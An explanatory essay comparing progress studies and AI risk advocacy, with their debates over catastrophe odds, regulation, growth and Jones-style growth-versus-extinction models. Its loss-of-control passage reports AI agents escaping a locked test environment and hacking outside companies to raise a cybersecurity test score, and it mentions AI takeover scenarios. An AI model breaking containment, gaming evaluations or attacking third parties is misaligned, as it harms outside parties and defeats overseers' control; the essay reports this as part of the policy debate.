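# Progress Studies and AI Risk Concern: Where They Agree, Where They Diverge, and Whether They Can Share an Agenda

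## The two movements and what they want

Progress studies is an intellectual movement that investigates why science, technology and living standards improve, and how to make them improve faster. AI risk advocates are people and organisations mainly concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Both movements developed largely among Californian technologists and economics bloggers, share some funders, and want several of the same things from government. They disagree about how fast companies should develop AI and how much growth is worth giving up to make it safe. Whether they could still reach a lasting agreement on AI policies depends first on what each movement wants.

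### Where progress studies came from

In July 2019 Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen published "We Need a New Science of Progress" in *The Atlantic*. By progress they meant the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complained that nobody studied this as a subject of its own, in the extract Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution as *We need a new science of progress* (2019). For example, several fields study how to pick out and train talented students. Psychometricians know which tests predict success, sociologists know how people find talent through networks, and education researchers know about talent-search programmes, but they don't necessarily go to the same conferences or publish in the same journals.

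Collison and Cowen wanted a field that would bring this knowledge together and act on it. Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019) quotes them as saying that the new discipline should "concoct policies and prescriptions" that help people generate more useful progress. Progress studies therefore aimed at reform from the start, and its goal of speeding things up was always likely to bring it into conflict with people who think some things should go slower.

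The urgency comes from a claim that progress has slowed. Productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't account for, has been weak in rich countries since the 1970s. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues offered the best-known explanation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They worked from a simple equation:

productivity growth = research productivity × number of researchers

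Dividing a field's growth rate by its number of researchers gives the contribution per researcher. The density of transistors on computer chips grew about 35% a year for half a century, but the effective number of researchers working on it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the contribution per researcher fell about 7% a year. Yields of major American crops kept growing at 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009 while the research effort behind them grew between sixfold and 24-fold. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed.

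The magazine Asterisk has published a good objection to this, which is that the division lumps together the invention and everything that happens to it afterwards. If plant breeders produce a better seed and farmers don't buy it, yields stagnate and the breeders' research looks unproductive. Teresa Fort and colleagues, in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), tried to measure invention more directly, with patents per dollar of research spending. For the average firm, that ratio has risen 50% since 1977. The data are too noisy to be sure of the rise, but they don't show the fall that Bloom's account predicts. Firms also produce three times as many "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier ones and resembles later ones. But the stock market's valuation of the average patent has dropped.

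Patent counts also depend on patent law and firms' filing habits, so this evidence isn't conclusive. There is a slowdown whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects what progress advocates should do. They should reform science funding if the problem is in the laboratory, and help new firms displace old ones if it is in the market.

### Its branches

In Collier and Crawford's 2024 dialogue, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Jason Crawford, who founded an institute for the cause, divides the progress movement by politics and by subject. Politically, it runs from libertarian-leaning advocates of growth through left-leaning "supply-side progressives" to a right-leaning camp that talks of "American dynamism". By subject, it includes YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard"), who want cities to allow more housing; people in metascience, who study how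 research institutions work and how to fund them better; and ecomodernists, who want to solve environmental problems with technology and growth. All of them think that science, technology and economic growth are good and that there should be more of each.

Crawford's Roots of Progress Institute works on culture, through a fellowship that trains writers and an annual conference. The three tracks it set up for the October 2026 conference in Berkeley included one on AI and robotics and another on security and resilience, so AI danger fit within the programme.

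The Institute for Progress is a Washington policy think tank. Its launch essay, *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022), lists examples of what bothers the whole movement. American scientists who lead grants report spending 44% of their time on grant paperwork and similar chores. The average age of a lead investigator at the National Institutes of Health rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. A subway extension in New York costs up to 15 times as much per kilometre as one in other cities. On this view, the remedy is a more capable government and fewer points at which somebody can veto a project. By November 2026 the Institute for Progress was publishing on building permits, transit, skilled immigration, drug trials and AI.

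The Institute for Progress is not typical of progress studies, however. Its founding mission pairs faster progress with "safeguarding humanity's future", and biosecurity was one of its three initial subjects. It also took its rule for choosing issues (they should be important, neglected and tractable) from effective altruism, the movement closest to AI risk advocacy. Its agreement with AI risk advocates is therefore weaker evidence about progress studies as a whole than it may seem.

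### Abundance and accelerationism

Outsiders often confuse progress studies with two neighbours. One is the abundance movement, a political current that wants government to make it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure. In *Varieties of Abundance* (2025), the fullest account of the movement, the political scientist Steven Teles writes that its supporters all want to solve problems by increasing supply and face the same two obstacles. The first is the power of incumbents, such as homeowners who block new homes. The second is a lack of state capacity, which is a government's ability to understand a problem, decide what to do, and do it well. Teles argues that this ability lies in routines, reputation and organisational culture, and that improving it can require more civil servants or fewer.

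Teles counts six varieties of abundance, from a socialist "Red Plenty" to a "Dark Abundance" close to the technology wing of the Trump coalition. Progress studies best fits the one he calls "Abundance Dynamism". Its adherents trust markets and decentralised invention, but they want the state to be strong and well paid within a narrow remit, a position Cowen calls "state capacity libertarianism". The overlap with the rest of the movement is partial, since someone can campaign for apartments and railways without any view on how fast science should move. Teles presents his categories as ideal types and partly as predictions, so they are more useful for comparing positions than for describing who currently holds them. He expects considerable conflict within the abundance movement between people keen on digital technology, above all AI, and people who see the future in physical industry.

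Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with little or no AI-specific regulation. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote their best-known text, a 2023 manifesto that includes the line "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023). Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reported that he also included "existential risk" in a list of enemy ideas. The term means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, which is the other side's central worry.

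Crawford took care to distance himself from "effective accelerationism", an online movement of that period. In *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, an essay on his blog, he wrote that he liked the movement's vibes but that it had little to it beyond "memes and vibes". He held that "safety is a part of progress, not something opposed to it". An agreement between Crawford and AI risk advocates would therefore not bind anyone in Andreessen's camp, which has money and political weight of its own.

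### AI risk advocates

Many AI risk advocates come out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Clara Collier, Crawford's counterpart in the Collier and Crawford dialogue, disputes the common account that the movement started with global poverty and later shifted to AI. By her account, around 2007 to 2009, philosophers at Oxford were urging people to give to the global poor, the founders of the charity evaluator GiveWell were working out which charities deserved the money, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was already debating whether superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. These groups later worked together often but never fully merged. An effective altruist may therefore have no special interest in AI, and plenty of people who fear AI have no connection to the movement.

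Some employees of the AI companies also share the fear. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a July 2026 letter asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI if necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) at the developer Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more pessimistic. He describes expert opinion as split between a 2–20% and a 90%-plus chance that AI destroys civilisation, in remarks that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. These figures are personal guesses, and Collier, who takes the danger seriously, warns that such figures give a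 false sense of rigour and that people quoting them often mean different outcomes.

AI risk advocates name three main dangers, and the Institute for Progress gives a sober account of each in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026):

- **Misuse.** Somebody uses an AI system to design a dangerous virus, and nobody can make a countermeasure in time. Models can already design working viral genomes, and they beat human virologists on questions about fixing laboratory procedures.
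- **Loss of control.** An AI system does something harmful that its makers did not intend and fail to stop. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts, they were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.
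- **Concentration of power.** One company keeps for itself AI systems far better than anything the public can use, and gains a lasting advantage in, say, hacking or mass persuasion.

The evidence for the three risks is uneven. Loss of control has already happened in a mild form. The ingredients for misuse exist, although designing a genome on a computer is a long way from starting a pandemic. The Institute for Progress itself describes concentration of power as speculative, supported mainly by history, in which companies have often sought power and abused it.

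### Steering, pacing and pausing

AI risk advocates want different responses to these dangers, and much of the argument with progress studies goes wrong because people mistake other proposals for calls to stop AI development.

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, and Collier finds his original essay startling to read now. Bostrom thought that humanity might need to build general AI *sooner*, as a defence against self-replicating nanotechnology. He thought bans would not work, but that people could at least influence the order in which technologies arrive. Current examples include security checks on machines that synthesise DNA, systems that detect viruses in wastewater, and ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. All of these require building something, which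 is why the idea appeals to people in both movements.

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without necessarily stopping it. The usual target is automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train more capable AI systems. A pause is a complete stop, usually temporary, to training or releasing more capable AI. A single company can pause on its own, as OpenAI did when it paused its model training after the July break-in.

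Journalists and companies blur "pause" and "slowdown". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) mentions only a pause in its headline but describes a proposal to pause temporarily "or at least slow down". The difference has political consequences. Mowshowitz credits the July letter's wide support partly to its use of "pace" instead of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", and to its asking only for the means to slow down later. People who fear a permanent ban could therefore sign it.

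### Why the dispute is now practical

This was an argument about the future until AI systems began doing long stretches of skilled work by themselves. Within a week in 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, said it had built an "automated research intern", and disclosed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Researchers track the trend by how long the tasks an AI system can complete would take a human. For software work, the Institute for Progress reported in August, that length has been doubling in a matter of months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with a similar time budget achieved 23%. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. Governments and companies now have to take positions on how fast AI development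 should go. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on the idea of a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### What would count as a shared agenda

Two groups can back the same bill for reasons that will not last. A joint agenda is stable only if each side wants every item for its own reasons and would still want it if AI progressed faster or slower than that side expects.

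Both movements can support early warning of pandemics however AI develops. In 2022 the Institute for Progress wanted virus sequencing, wastewater monitoring and spare vaccine factories because of Covid, influenza and malaria. AI risk advocates want them because of engineered viruses. If AI stalls, the natural diseases will still be there, and if it advances quickly, both movements will have more reason to want these measures.

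A progress advocate might support preparations for pacing mainly to head off something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. That reason is sensible, and the Institute for Progress offers a version of it among others, but it no longer applies once the threat of a ban fades. Similarly, a risk advocate might support building data centres in America so that American officials can oversee them, but might well want construction to stop if automated research took off next spring.

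The Institute for Progress uses a similar filter for its own recommendations. One of its five criteria is that a measure should have benefits even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. The stability test also covers the case where those dangers arrive sooner than anyone planned for, which is when a progress advocate's support for caution, or a risk advocate's support for building, comes under the most strain. This is a demanding test, since many useful laws rest on trades in which each side accepts something it dislikes. Such trades can last for years, but only while both sides still need them.

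No single kind of evidence settles whether an agenda of this sort exists. Essays by members of the two movements give their stated reasons, which they may not act on. Economic models estimate how much danger a given gain in growth would justify, but the estimates depend heavily on numbers the modeller has to choose. Past technologies such as nuclear power show what effects caution had, but AI may help design its successors, which reactors never did. Policy proposals show where the two sides overlap on paper, though think tanks tend to write them with agreement in mind. Records of bills, donations and votes show what people did when they had something to lose, but seldom why they did it, and the stability test depends on their reasons. An essay friendly to the other movement therefore counts for more when its author's allies later put money or votes behind the same position, and for much less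 when they don't.

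## What the two sides have written about each other

People in the two movements have argued with each other in writing since 2021, at first on a web forum and lately in a bad-tempered exchange of open letters. Fewer than a dozen named writers have made most of the arguments, and they keep returning to the same six disagreements. Evidence could settle some of these, but others are differences in values or temperament.

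### The exchanges, 2021 to 2026

When the argument started, both sides thought that the Industrial Revolution had done enormous good and that most people undervalued it. Effective altruists also counted the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb as turning points, because nuclear weapons gave humanity the means to destroy itself.

In 2021 Crawford posted *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* on a forum for effective altruists ("XR" stands for existential risk). He compared humanity to people in a car on the highway of progress. In his analogy, both sides like the trip and would like to go faster, as long as the car doesn't crash. The existential-risk side thinks the car is out of control and wants a better grip on the wheel before anyone accelerates. Progress people think the car is already slowing down, so they want to speed it up and see better steering as necessary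 but secondary. Some other passengers are yelling to turn round, and a few are trying to sabotage the car.

Nick Whitaker, who counts himself part of the progress community, discussed the question later that year in a series of posts. In the second, *The Crux*, he doubted that the two groups had a deep philosophical conflict. He thought they differed mostly in mood and emphasis and had barely engaged with each other. According to Whitaker, Cowen cut discussion of existential risk from drafts of his book *Stubborn Attachments* because he had come to think growth was more underrated. Whitaker ended the series in December 2021 by urging the two groups to work together, arguing that both would benefit.

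The tone sharpened once the public could use ChatGPT. In March 2023 Cowen argued on his blog that nobody can foresee where AI leads and that humanity should go ahead anyway. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rebutted him within days. The 2024 dialogue between Collier and Crawford was much friendlier. In December 2024 Michael Nielsen, a scientist who had written a book on neural networks and then wondered whether he should take it offline, published *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* In September 2025 Robert Wiblin interviewed Dean Ball for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. Ball had been the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

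In September 2026 Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker, whose 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* defends the record of progress, declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport. Alexander answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker replied at much greater length in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

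These writers don't represent their movements well. Collier edits a magazine, is not a longtermist (someone who holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority), and insists that effective altruists have no single set of opinions on AI policy. Crawford says he wouldn't want a strongly unified progress agenda. Pinker defends progress but doesn't speak for any part of progress studies, and Ball is a policy analyst who has worked for a White House. Whitaker's only survey data showed that 72% of effective altruists in 2019 placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and he could only guess about the progress community. Selection also skews the exchanges, because people who write long, courteous letters to the other side already think it worth talking to. The exchanges therefore explain the arguments well but give almost no evidence of how many people accept each one, or what compromises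 those people would tolerate.

### Whether catastrophe has a probability

In his dialogue with Collier, Crawford said that effective altruists think people may, and more or less must, put a probability on any claim. He said progress people are more likely to invoke Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which covers situations with so many unknowns that any probability would be made up. Many progress people therefore refuse to give odds of an AI catastrophe.

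Cowen's 2023 essay is the best-known version of this position. He compared AI to the printing press, whose consequences, good and terrible, nobody in Gutenberg's time could have predicted. He considered catastrophe one distant possibility among many, and he put little trust in long arguments for any one of them. Alexander called this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He gave the example of astronomers seeing an enormous alien starship heading for Earth. Not knowing what it would do wouldn't reassure anyone.

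Alexander's reply undermines the inference, but Cowen had other reasons for going ahead, including that rivals would build AI anyway. Someone who thinks the odds are unknowable can still prefer the risks of building AI to the risks of letting someone else build it.

Collier's objection is more fundamental, because she denies that the odds are unknowable. She points out that most arguments about AI risk rest on observations of existing technology and claims about how it may perform over a few years or decades. Anyone who calls all of that unknowable would have to believe that we can't tell whether we are heading for explosive growth or a few more centuries of business as usual. She finds it more plausible to say that the case against doom is overwhelming, but that is a claim about the world, and anyone who makes it has to defend it with evidence.

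She is right that forecasting AI is possible. Researchers who extrapolated the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can finish have done fairly well. But forecasting extinction is different, because nobody can check a method against past cases. Pinker criticises extinction forecasts on this point. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI exterminating humanity at between one in five and one in three, and he dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes in her satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. His criticism of the precise numbers is fair, but it doesn't show that the chance is small, and it would apply equally to a confident estimate of one in ten thousand.

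Sceptics also want a detailed account of how a catastrophe would happen, and Nielsen explains why they may never get a satisfying one. A route to disaster that a human can describe today doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. A really convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster. People who can think of a workable route are reluctant to publish it. These are good reasons for the lack of detail, but they also make the claim very hard to refute, which a sceptic can reasonably hold against it. AI risk advocates do better when they point to smaller events that have happened, such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, than when they ask people to trust their intuitions.

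Ball, however, is willing to use numbers. He told Wiblin that he puts the probability of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. But he thinks a government needs considerably more confidence to impose a speculation on millions of people than an individual needs to place a private bet. This shifts the dispute from forecasting to law, and better forecasts would narrow it but not end it. How much protection to seek against a poorly measured danger depends partly on how much someone minds overestimating or underestimating it.

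### Whether progress is fragile

Crawford thinks that effective altruists see progress as so powerful that even their full effort might delay it by only a decade or two. He and his allies see it as fragile. In his dialogue with Collier, he said that inventive periods were brief for most of history, and that the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. He worries about public hostility to technology and thinks effective altruists hardly notice it. He complains that they talk about "coordination" problems as if the self-driving car company Waymo and the San Francisco mob that set fire to one of its cars merely needed to coordinate better.

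The replies to Crawford's 2021 post partly support him. One commenter, asked about people who oppose progress, answered, "In practice I don't think much about them." Another agreed that stagnation lasting centuries was a real risk, since slower population growth means fewer researchers, but judged it much less likely than other threats to humanity's future. If AI could do the research, the shortage of researchers would disappear.

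Each side is right about different technologies. Homeowners can stop an apartment block, and a frightened public can badly damage an industry, as Collier concedes when she calls the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible mistake. Frontier AI has had much more momentum. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from AI company employees, said that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. This is a strong reason to doubt that modest safety rules would kill AI, but weaker evidence about severe rules, which nobody has tried.

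This is therefore a factual question, which people can investigate one technology at a time. The answer also affects strategy. In 2021 a commenter under Crawford's post wrote that people worried about AI generally preferred funding research on safe AI to a "diffuse and ineffective effort to slow the technology", which rivals would develop elsewhere. Someone who holds that view has little reason to fight progress advocates over speed, but the disagreement grows once AI risk advocates decide that slowing down is possible.

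### Telling protective technology from dangerous technology

Effective altruists often offer differential technological development as a compromise, and Crawford accepts it in principle. He told Collier that progress has more than one dimension, and that society can and should steer which technologies it creates. But he complains that he hears a lot of abstract advocacy for the idea and little analysis of what to do in particular fields. Without that analysis, he says, it turns into generic calls to slow or halt a field, which he thought was happening to AI in 2024.

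Crawford uses Bostrom's early worry about nanotechnology as an example of how hard it is to foresee the details that matter. Nielsen gives a more general reason to doubt such foresight. He uses "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple procedure with which a small group could do catastrophic damage. Whether a discovery amounts to one depends on what else exists when it arrives. A germ that devastates one population may do nothing to an immune one, and missiles matter less to a country that built an effective shield first. So a technology has no fixed level of danger that an expert can identify in advance. Nielsen also fears that some recipes would defeat any defence, in which case the only protection would be not to develop the science behind them.

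Yet the two movements agree on some technologies, such as germ-killing ultraviolet light. Collier's friends wanted it as a defence against engineered pandemics. She recalls telling them that progress people might fund a study of it because ordinary respiratory disease lowers productivity, and about two days later Crawford tweeted that argument. Whitaker makes a similar point about mRNA vaccines. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may hold a black one, a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Whitaker adds that the urn may also contain "safety balls" that protect against the black ones, and nobody knows how many there are of either.

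Biology offers these clear cases because a detector or a vaccine has few harmful uses. General AI systems are harder to classify. Ball's example is open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. He entered the field to defend them because he fears the power an AI company worth $50 trillion would have, and he thinks widely available models would spread that power. In the same interview, he conceded that open models might turn out to be terrible. Evidence that settles the question might come only after the models are released, when nobody can recall them.

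### Whether to regulate before the danger is clear

If people can't yet tell which uses of AI are dangerous, they may write the wrong rules. Crawford and Ball both fear this, though they object to different things.

Crawford told Collier that he wants thorough testing of models before release, monitoring once they are in use, company plans to tighten safeguards as models grow more capable, and better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks from any source. But he objects to a government agency that must approve AI systems before release, above all one that sees its job as ensuring they are "proven safe". He also opposes licences for AI chips, computing clusters and training runs. He thinks such rules would invite overreach that slows or stops the field, and that enforcing them worldwide would require a frightening expansion of surveillance.

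Crawford prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body whose engineers devised standards for electrical parts, firefighting equipment and building materials in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. He credits them with a dramatic fall in fires. Collier answered that competent regulators can also be good for an industry, citing aviation. Both examples come from fields where accidents were frequent and limited in scale, so testers could learn from each one. That approach suits everyday AI failures well, but it helps less with a disaster so large that even one would be unacceptable.

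Ball argues against early regulation because of what he calls path dependency. Rules create institutions and interests that outlast the reasons for them, so an early mistake may be hard to undo. In the account Wiblin published, Ball lists several possible mistakes. Legislators could target rogue AI when the real problem is concentrated power. They could regulate models by the computing power used to train them, a measure Ball expects to age badly, when they should regulate companies. They could also give enforcement to a body that industries then capture to protect jobs.

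He adds that nobody yet knows what shape the technology will take. AI systems might learn on the job by keeping an ever longer record of past work in view, or by updating their own weights, and he thinks the two would need completely different oversight. Advanced AI may also transform government, which would make it odd to extend old agencies now. He also holds that a democratic government should react to its citizens instead of anticipating what they will want.

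His exceptions narrow the argument considerably. He supports early action where the threat is well defined, as with computers that could break today's encryption, and in biosecurity and cybersecurity, where specific technical fixes exist. He also supports transparency requirements and whistleblower protection, because they help in almost any future. He prefers something like bank supervision, in which examiners continuously monitor a company's practices, to approving each product. He had said that he would respond to evidence, and after opposing one California safety bill in 2024 he supported its successor in 2025, partly because he was impressed by the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

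The weak point in Ball's case for waiting is that waiting also creates path dependency. While government holds back, companies grow, customers come to rely on them, and both gain reasons to resist later rules. Ball himself expects screenwriters, therapists and teachers' unions to win rules that protect their jobs, so a country that delays safety law may end up with many AI rules but few about safety. He also grants that markets, insurance and lawsuits won't deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes, and that government is best placed to handle them. His disagreement with many AI risk advocates is therefore mostly about which measures are understood well enough to adopt now. That is partly a factual question, so his list of exceptions could grow as evidence comes in.

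### Whose welfare counts

One reply to Crawford's 2021 post reworked his metaphor. The commenter suggested that for progress people, the journey is like a road trip, where time is short, the sights are the point, and driving too carefully wastes the holiday. For many longtermists, it is more like moving away for good from somewhere unpleasant, so arriving matters far more than arriving soon. The commenter estimated that a delay of ten million years would forfeit only about 1% of what humanity could eventually achieve.

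Crawford asked whether people concerned about existential risk would accept any sacrifice for the slightest reduction in it. If so, he thought, they were victims of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gives up anything for a tiny chance of an astronomically large reward. He pointed out that ending poverty a century later than necessary would be close to a global catastrophe. Commenters replied that most longtermists wouldn't go that far, and that they considered the risk far from tiny. One thought that people working on AI safety could cut existential risk by about three percentage points.

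Whitaker uses arithmetic to show where the moral frame starts to matter. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, it has about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Cowen has guessed that it will last 600 to 700 years. Over that span, faster growth would compound into enormous gains, but civilisation would never reach the stars, so there would be no future in space for safety work to protect.

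Whitaker then imagines a choice between two sets of policies. One gives 1% annual economic growth and a 2% chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The other gives 2.5% growth and a 1% chance. After a century, people would be about 12 times as rich as at the start under the faster policies, and less than three times as rich under the slower ones. Anyone who counts trillions of future people equally will still choose slow growth, because it doubles the chance that those people exist. According to Whitaker, Cowen regards betting on chances below 2% as Pascalian. Whitaker himself couldn't say which policies he would choose.

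Crawford and Collier disagree about values, which no experiment will settle, and they moved on after stating their positions. Crawford told Collier that he is neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. He wants to live in a world of progress, and wants the same for the people he cares about, now and in the future. Collier is roughly a utilitarian, and it weighs on her that each dollar diverted from the best global health charities would have saved about one three-thousandth of a life.

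The difference in moral frames matters less for AI. If the chance of catastrophe within a few decades is several per cent, it threatens people alive today, and an enlightened egoist with children has ample reason to care. A commenter made this argument in 2021, estimating that work on AI and biological risk would do more than the progress agenda even for the current generation. The moral frames lead to different conclusions when the risk is already low and the question is how many years of growth to give up to reduce it further. Economists have tried to estimate this trade-off with formal models.

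### How large and how fast AI's effects will be

Whitaker wrote in 2021 that the progress movement "only truly makes sense" if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, is not coming soon. If it were, he argued, growth would come without reformers' work on permits and grant paperwork. He cited surveys in which experts put the chance of such AI by 2100 at 70–80%, and a more conservative report with a central estimate of about 20%. The timing of such AI seemed to him the most fundamental practical disagreement between the groups, and one they had hardly debated.

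The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are at one end of the debate. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity. They argue that laboratories may improve their methods quickly, but useful products follow more slowly, and widespread adoption more slowly still, because organisations have to change how they work. Large economic effects would therefore take decades. They want governments to build resilience instead of trying to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands. Late in 2025 they wrote a joint article with people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Both groups agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong general AI exists, and that strong general AI deployed in the near future would not be normal. Much of their dispute is therefore about when strong general AI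 will arrive.

Pinker argues that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity, which they extrapolate from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs no theory of intelligence, only the common-sense fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be more intelligent still. He also cites research that finds a general factor of cognitive ability in rats and primates, and notes that the AI models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

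Alexander's view of whether the models would improve has held up better than Pinker's. In 2022 they argued over systems that could not reliably add one trophy to two, and Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it. In 2023 Pinker cited a model's failure to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

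Pinker's point about experiment holds up, and people who take superintelligence seriously accept some of it. Ball doubts an overnight takeover because he thinks building infrastructure and replacing equipment will take decades. Nielsen agrees that science depends on facts that someone has to observe, sometimes over long periods, though he expects advanced AI to remove many of today's bottlenecks and run into new ones. Researchers can measure these constraints, and as they do, there is less room for disagreement about speed.

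Progress writers have already moved toward expecting rapid change from AI. In March 2026 Crawford wrote on his blog, *The Roots of Progress*, that he had spent six weeks directing AI agents that wrote software for him. He thought that teams of agents that could do the work of a whole software firm were a year or so away, with law, accounting and consulting to follow, and that the change was "underway in earnest". In February he had shared Cowen's reaction to a run of company announcements, including one about a GPT-5 system that planned experiments for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing proteins by 40%. Cowen said it would "go down as some kind of turning point".

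Ball and Lifland agree that AI is moving fast but disagree about what to do. Ball expects superintelligence within 20 years and wants narrow rules that he is unlikely to regret. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the group behind *AI 2027*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. The group believes that learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years, and that companies' plans to hand the safety research to AI are vague. A long pause would give up a great deal of medicine and wealth for little extra safety if the companies are right that AI can do this research, but if Lifland is right, waiting for the problem to take shape, as Ball prefers, could use up the years in which people might have solved it.

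## Economic models that weigh growth against catastrophe

Ball and Lifland disagree, in effect, about how much medicine and wealth people should give up for a safer arrival of superintelligence. Several economists and one philosopher have modeled this tradeoff mathematically. The models can't settle the question because their results depend heavily on numbers nobody has measured, but they show which numbers matter most. Each movement will find some of the results awkward.

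Each model has an imaginary planner who chooses on everyone's behalf. The planner multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. People who refuse to put a probability on catastrophe, as many in the progress movement do, will object to this method.

### How much risk a richer world is worth

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked the bluntest version of the question. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a small chance of killing everyone. When should people switch it off? Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, shows that another year is worth having as long as

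yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption for an average American today. Policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

In Jones's example, if the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the expected loss from another year of AI equals 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should continue. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop immediately. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". Experts disagree about the risk by much more than the one percentage point that reverses the decision here.

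Even when the AI is worth running, people should eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable as they get richer. At a 1% annual risk of extinction, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on the risk-aversion parameter, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. With a parameter of 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with 3 it adds a quarter as much. In the logarithmic case, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a parameter of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk.

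### A simplified example: one gamble on a 55-fold gain

The following example is a simplification. It ignores time and treats AI as a single gamble that either multiplies everyone's consumption by 55 for good or kills everyone. Today's consumption counts as 1 and death counts as zero. If u is the well-being from a year of life at a given level of consumption, the gamble is worth taking when

(1 − extinction risk) × u(55) ≥ u(1)

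so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − u(1)/u(55). For a year of life to be worth six times a year's consumption, u(1) has to equal 6, and the constant in each formula below makes that true.

| Risk-aversion parameter | Well-being at consumption c | u(1) | u(55) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln c | 6 | 10.01 | 1 − 6/10.01 = 40% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.98 | 1 − 6/6.98 = 14% |
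| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6 | 6.50 | 1 − 6/6.50 = 8% |

The acceptable risk varies so much because a 55-fold gain makes a year of life 67% better under logarithmic utility, 16% better with a parameter of 2, and only 8% better with 3, while people stand to lose the same amount in each case. With a parameter of 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 14.3%, compared with 14.1% for the 55-fold gain, because well-being can never exceed 7.

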